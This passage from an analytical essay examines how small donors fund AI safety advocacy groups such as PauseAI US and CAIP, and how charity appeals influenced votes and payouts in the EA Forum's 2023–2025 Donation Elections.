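This time, PauseAI US (2024) gave a budget of about $295,000 a year, nearly all of it for salaries. That is about $8,200 a month for each of the three staff it named, which falls between the 2023 prices of a PIBBSS affiliate and a MATS scholar. Its lobbyist had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August and planned to reach more than 50 others over the next six months. These office counts measure effort, but Elmore expected most of the benefit to come from making moderate safety laws seem more acceptable, which is very hard to trace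 to one group.

PauseAI US had money only until the end of 2024 because the SFF had given it nothing in its main round. It asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025 and raised about $100,000 through Manifund, $90,000 of which came from one person who gave a bitcoin. Individual giving kept the group going, but mostly through that one gift rather than the small donations an earlier post had discussed.

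In 2025 CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would close within 30 days without new money, and CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* later reported that it was winding down. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. A former employee wrote that nobody knew how much difference this had made. He thought CAIP had hired too fast and put people in the wrong roles, but also that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. Funders worried that a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in bad laws. Those fears are reasonable, and small donors can't easily check them because much lobbying happens in private.

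The closure became part of a wider argument about whether donors should pay for research or advocacy. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe (2025) estimated that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio was backwards. He wrote that good policy ideas don't become law unless people push for them. Michael Dickens, an individual donor, had reached a similar view in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) because he doubted that alignment research would succeed before superintelligent AI arrived.

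In 2026 another Forum user extended Elmore's tax argument to rich donors. Under the new US rules, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can't deduct the first $25,000, and saves tax at 35% on the rest. The gift really costs:

$1,000,000 − 35% × $975,000 = $658,750

The same donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost. The lobbying group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. The post argued that it easily could, because the AI industry had spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) working on AI safety had spent $310,000. That gap shows that the safety side had little money, but it doesn't show whether another $100,000 would change a vote.

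A commenter replied that the tax category mattered less than the kind of work, because advocacy groups registered as charities were short of money too. The experience of PauseAI US supports that view, since it struggled to raise money from large funders even though gifts to it were tax-deductible. It has since found a larger backer in the Future of Life Institute, whose *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant for raising public awareness and organising supporters, enough for about eight months at the group's 2024 budget.

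## Rethink Priorities and the Donation Election: how appeals became votes

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that works on animal welfare, global health, AI policy and the effective altruism community itself. On 21 November, the last day of Marginal Funding Week, its co-founder Peter Wildeford published an appeal for donations and for votes in the Donation Election, which would open ten days later. The organisation sought at least $110,000 from people giving less than $100,000 each, and had already raised about $25,000 of that (Rethink Priorities, 2023). In total, it was several hundred thousand dollars short of funding its plans for 2024.

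Wildeford expected readers to ask why large funders didn't give more. Rethink Priorities did much of its research for paying clients, who often let it publish the results but didn't pay for the extra work this took, such as removing private information and getting experts' permission to quote them. Wildeford put the cost of that work at $1,000 to $10,000 a report, and the global health team alone had more than 20 reports waiting to be published. Large funders also tended to want proof that an idea worked before they backed it. Other projects, such as the EA Survey, which tracks who belongs to the community and what they think, helped many groups a little, so no single group wanted to pay for them. Individual donors had covered about half of the survey's cost.

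One reader worried that Rethink Priorities depended so heavily on Open Philanthropy that its researchers might hold back findings the foundation disliked. The reader asked for a written policy on this and for the average cost of a published report. The reader saw this dependence as a reason to consider giving to more independent researchers instead, though more small donors would reduce it. Another commenter asked why Rethink Priorities didn't offer new researchers lower salaries if it found them easy to hire.

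### A list that was mostly not about AI

Besides the unpublished reports, Wildeford priced 18 projects at a total of about $2.4 million to $2.5 million. Three of them concerned AI or the far future:

- **An additional AI policy researcher ($114,000).** Rethink Priorities would train a capable generalist with little experience of AI policy. The price covered $69,000 in salary, $24,000 in taxes, benefits, travel and training, and $21,000 in running costs.
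- **A study of AI risk messages ($40,000).** Experiments would test which arguments persuade different audiences, including whether stark warnings of extinction help or backfire. They would also test whether facts such as expert opinion change people's views.
- **A review of a failed plan ($15,000).** A team had spent 2023 looking for outside founders to start projects that might protect the far future, then decided to run such projects itself. The review would explain what happened to 20 of its ideas.

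These three came to $169,000, about 7% of the total. Eight animal welfare projects came to $948,000. The largest item was $500,000 for research on how to choose between causes. The $110,000 goal was slightly less than the cost of the AI policy researcher.

Wildeford also estimated that Rethink Priorities employed or hosted about 40 people working to reduce existential risk from AI, or 3% to 10% of everyone doing such work worldwide. The estimate included staff at Apollo Research and Epoch, whose administration Rethink Priorities handled. Because it counted people the organization already supported, it gives little indication of what a marginal donation would add. Donors who cared mainly about AI could restrict their gifts to that work, but Wildeford preferred unrestricted money because it let staff try ideas before a large funder was interested.

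He put $1,000 of his own money into the election's pot and promised to do everything he could to win it back for Rethink Priorities. The Forum's organisers were warier of campaigns aimed at outsiders. Toby Tremlett, who worked on the Forum's giving events, told organisations in *tobytrem's quick takes* that they could tell their supporters about the election but should not ask for their votes. He wanted the result to reflect what Forum users thought a donation would achieve, and a charity with a large network could easily distort the result.

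### Getting on the ballot

CEA's Forum team chose a starting list of candidates. Until 21 November, users could add others by filling in a form and raising at least $50 for each. A candidate had to be on a list of projects that Giving What We Can could raise money for, because its website handled the fundraisers. Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate* page for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has a $50 target and a note that donating there does not count as a vote.

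This restriction is probably why nobody could vote for MATS, PIBBSS or CEEALAR. Lizka's guide to the candidates listed them in a separate section for other projects. Three charities that had tried to join the ballot were also there, including Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on catastrophic risks in Spanish-speaking countries. The other possibility is that MATS, PIBBSS and CEEALAR were eligible but nobody nominated them in time, which also would have had nothing to do with the quality of their appeals.

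The guide covered 24 candidates. Six worked across several causes, seven on animal welfare, six on catastrophic risks and the far future, and five on global health. The two most closely tied to AI safety were the LTFF and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe.

Most entries gave a sentence or two on what extra donations would buy, followed by some evidence of past results. The LTFF's entry included only two of its ten narrowly rejected grants and omitted their costs. The first was apparently the only one of the ten that didn't involve AI. The entry for Rethink Priorities mentioned the EA Survey and its research on animals but not its AI work. MIRI's entry described its plans in six words: "More technical research and public outreach." MATS and PIBBSS, which nobody could vote for, still had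 their costs per person listed.

### How the count worked

The October plan had been to use approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they like. The organisers switched because they also wanted to know how strongly voters preferred one candidate to another. The new method, which Lizka (2023) announced in *Donation Election*, worked like this:

1. Each voter gave points to as many candidates as they liked, and the organisers rescaled the points so that every voter had the same total.
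2. The organisers added up the points and removed the candidate with the fewest.
3. Voters who had supported that candidate had their remaining points scaled back up to the full total, in the same proportions.
4. The count continued until three candidates were left, and those three split the money in proportion to their final points.

Suppose a voter gave 60 points to the LTFF, 30 to Rethink Priorities and 10 to the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds. If the LTFF goes out, 40 points are left, and the count scales them up to 100:

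Rethink Priorities: 30 ÷ 40 × 100 = 75

Animal Welfare Fund: 10 ÷ 40 × 100 = 25

Each ballot controlled about $102 of the final pot. This ballot would have sent about $77 to Rethink Priorities, about $25 to the Animal Welfare Fund and nothing to the voter's favourite.

If all of a voter's candidates were eliminated, their ballot was divided equally among the candidates still in. A voter who gave every point to the LTFF thus gave about $34 to each of the three winners, including the Animal Welfare Fund. About 27% of voters gave no points to any winner, so their ballots, together worth roughly $9,400, were split equally among the three. They could have avoided this by giving a single point to the likely winner they disliked least.

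Before voting opened, a commenter pointed out another flaw. A voter's points for their second choice could keep it in the count long enough to collect other people's points and overtake their first choice. The safest tactic was to give nearly all their points to their favourite, nearly all of the rest to their next choice, and so on. One voter reported doing this, but few others seem to have, since the typical voter gave their top candidate only about twice as many points as their second.

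### The result

The election drew 341 voters, about 8% of the Forum's active users in November. The fund totaled $34,856, almost exactly the size of an average LTFF grant, and included $5,000 in matching money from CEA.

| Candidate | Share of initial points | Voters who gave it any points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 13% | 41% | Won $12,847.75 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 10% | 28% | Last candidate eliminated |
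| Animal Welfare Fund | 9% | 33% | Won $10,657.07 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund | 9% | 37% | Won $11,351.11 |
| MIRI | 3% | 11% | Eliminated in round 10 of 21 |

The LTFF started in second place but finished fourth, behind a fund that gives seed money to new charities. No other candidate was the top choice of so large a share of the people who gave it points, but fewer people gave points to the LTFF than to the three candidates that finished ahead of it. As other candidates were eliminated, more of their points went to those three.

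The six candidates working on catastrophic risks received 22% of the initial points and none of the money. If the organisers had divided the pot in proportion to those points, the six would have shared about $7,700, including roughly $3,500 for the LTFF and $1,000 for MIRI. Rethink Priorities may still have spent some of its winnings on AI work, since it had an AI policy team. If it had spent its prize in the same proportions as Wildeford's list, about $900 would have gone to the three AI and far-future projects.

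Some other voting methods would have changed the winners. If the money had gone to the three candidates with the most initial points, the LTFF would have replaced Charity Entrepreneurship. Under approval voting, the original three would still have won if the organisers had counted any points at all as approval, or required at least 10% of a voter's points. With a 20% threshold, the LTFF would have made the top three.

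A rough recount by ranked-choice voting also left the LTFF fourth. That recount ignored any candidate that got less than 5% of a voter's points and broke ties at random, and Lizka warned people not to trust it too much. People might also have voted differently under other rules. The LTFF seems to have been close to winning a share under several methods, while MIRI was not close under any.

### Did the appeals change votes?

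The best evidence that appeals became votes comes from the voters' notes. Seventy-four people left a note about their choices, and many mentioned Wildeford's appeal. One called it "very convincing." Another gave Rethink Priorities more points after learning that it would use the money to compare the welfare of different species and the value of different causes. Voters also praised the EA Survey and the research on neglected animals. None of the published notes praised Rethink Priorities' AI policy work, so the appeal seems to have won votes mainly for the other projects it listed.

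The ballot also asked whether the Forum's Giving Season had changed people's donation priorities. About 32% said it had, but most of them chose "a bit", and only 16 people reported a noticeable or total change. The question covered the whole season, including debates and posts by people with no charity to promote. Those who reported a change tended to give more points to the three winners and fewer to MIRI, but they may already have differed from other voters before the season.

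One of those other posts, published by Ariel Simnegar on 19 November, probably had a large influence. It argued that Open Philanthropy should give animal welfare most of the money it spends on problems outside the far future. According to the EA Forum's index, the post scored 537 in readers' votes and drew 128 comments, while the election results post scored 124. Several voters named Simnegar's post as the reason they supported animal charities. Lizka's guide linked to it at the top of the animal welfare section, while the section on catastrophic risks had only a general link to arguments for that work.

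Some people had not relied on the posts at all, and a few wrote that they had used opinions formed before the election. Lizka urged people to vote even if they hadn't read everything, arguing that more votes usually produce a better combined judgement (*Vote in the Donation Election by 15 December*, 2023).

Four candidates had no description in the guide of what extra donations would buy, and three of them received 2% of the points or less. But several candidates with descriptions did just as badly, and better-known charities may have had more to link to. Without a group of voters who had not seen the appeals, we can't separate the appeals' effect from that of reputation or Simnegar's post. I think Wildeford's appeal won Rethink Priorities some votes, though the organization might have come first without them.

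The notes also help explain why the AI candidates did not do better. Several voters worked on reducing catastrophic risks but wanted their donations to go elsewhere, in some cases because they thought their own field needed people more than money. One believed ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster, was the only charity in the field where small donations mattered much. The LTFF had spent months arguing the opposite, with examples, but these voters either hadn't read its posts or weren't persuaded. One MIRI supporter wished other AI projects had been on the ballot and hoped MIRI would pass the money on to them.

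Later, when asking for donations to another election pot, Tremlett cited the voters' notes as evidence that posts had shifted donations towards animal welfare and Rethink Priorities. He added that the EA Survey had found an effect on people's giving too. The Forum team used a model to estimate that the 2023 season had raised between $23,500 and $1.24 million for charities beyond the pot. The season cost $30,000 to $35,000, mostly in staff time, which is more than the low estimate.

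### The elections of 2024 and 2025

From 2024, the organisers required candidates to post an appeal. The EA Forum said this was because the first week had brought in donations and appeared to have influenced votes. By the organisers' count, the number of full posts rose from 19 to 46. The rule also made the influence on votes harder to measure, since there were no longer any candidates without an appeal for comparison.

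The EA Forum's *Donation Election* (2024) rules required only that candidates be registered charities in the US or UK; they no longer had to be on Giving What We Can's list. The EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* page also lists projects that operate through such a charity as eligible. These changes made it easier for small AI safety groups like those left off the 2023 ballot to become candidates.

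In 2024, 485 people voted, this time by ranking the candidates. Rethink Priorities and the Animal Welfare Fund won again, along with the Shrimp Welfare Project. PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's group, was among the three strongest runners-up. More voters ranked it first than Rethink Priorities (43 to 32), but far fewer included it anywhere on their ballots. Of the 44 people who ranked every candidate, ten put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other charity. Like the LTFF the year before, it had keen supporters but too few people willing to make it their second or third choice.

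Donors put about $15,000 into the 2024 pot, roughly half as much as in 2023. The appeals may have raised more than the pot did. Tremlett (2025) estimated in *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* that organisations raised between $130,000 and $150,000 by posting during the 2024 season.

Turnout fell to 314 voters in 2025. The Animal Welfare Fund won $6,693.75, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation won $4,259.66 each. No group working mainly on AI safety has won a share in any of the three elections.
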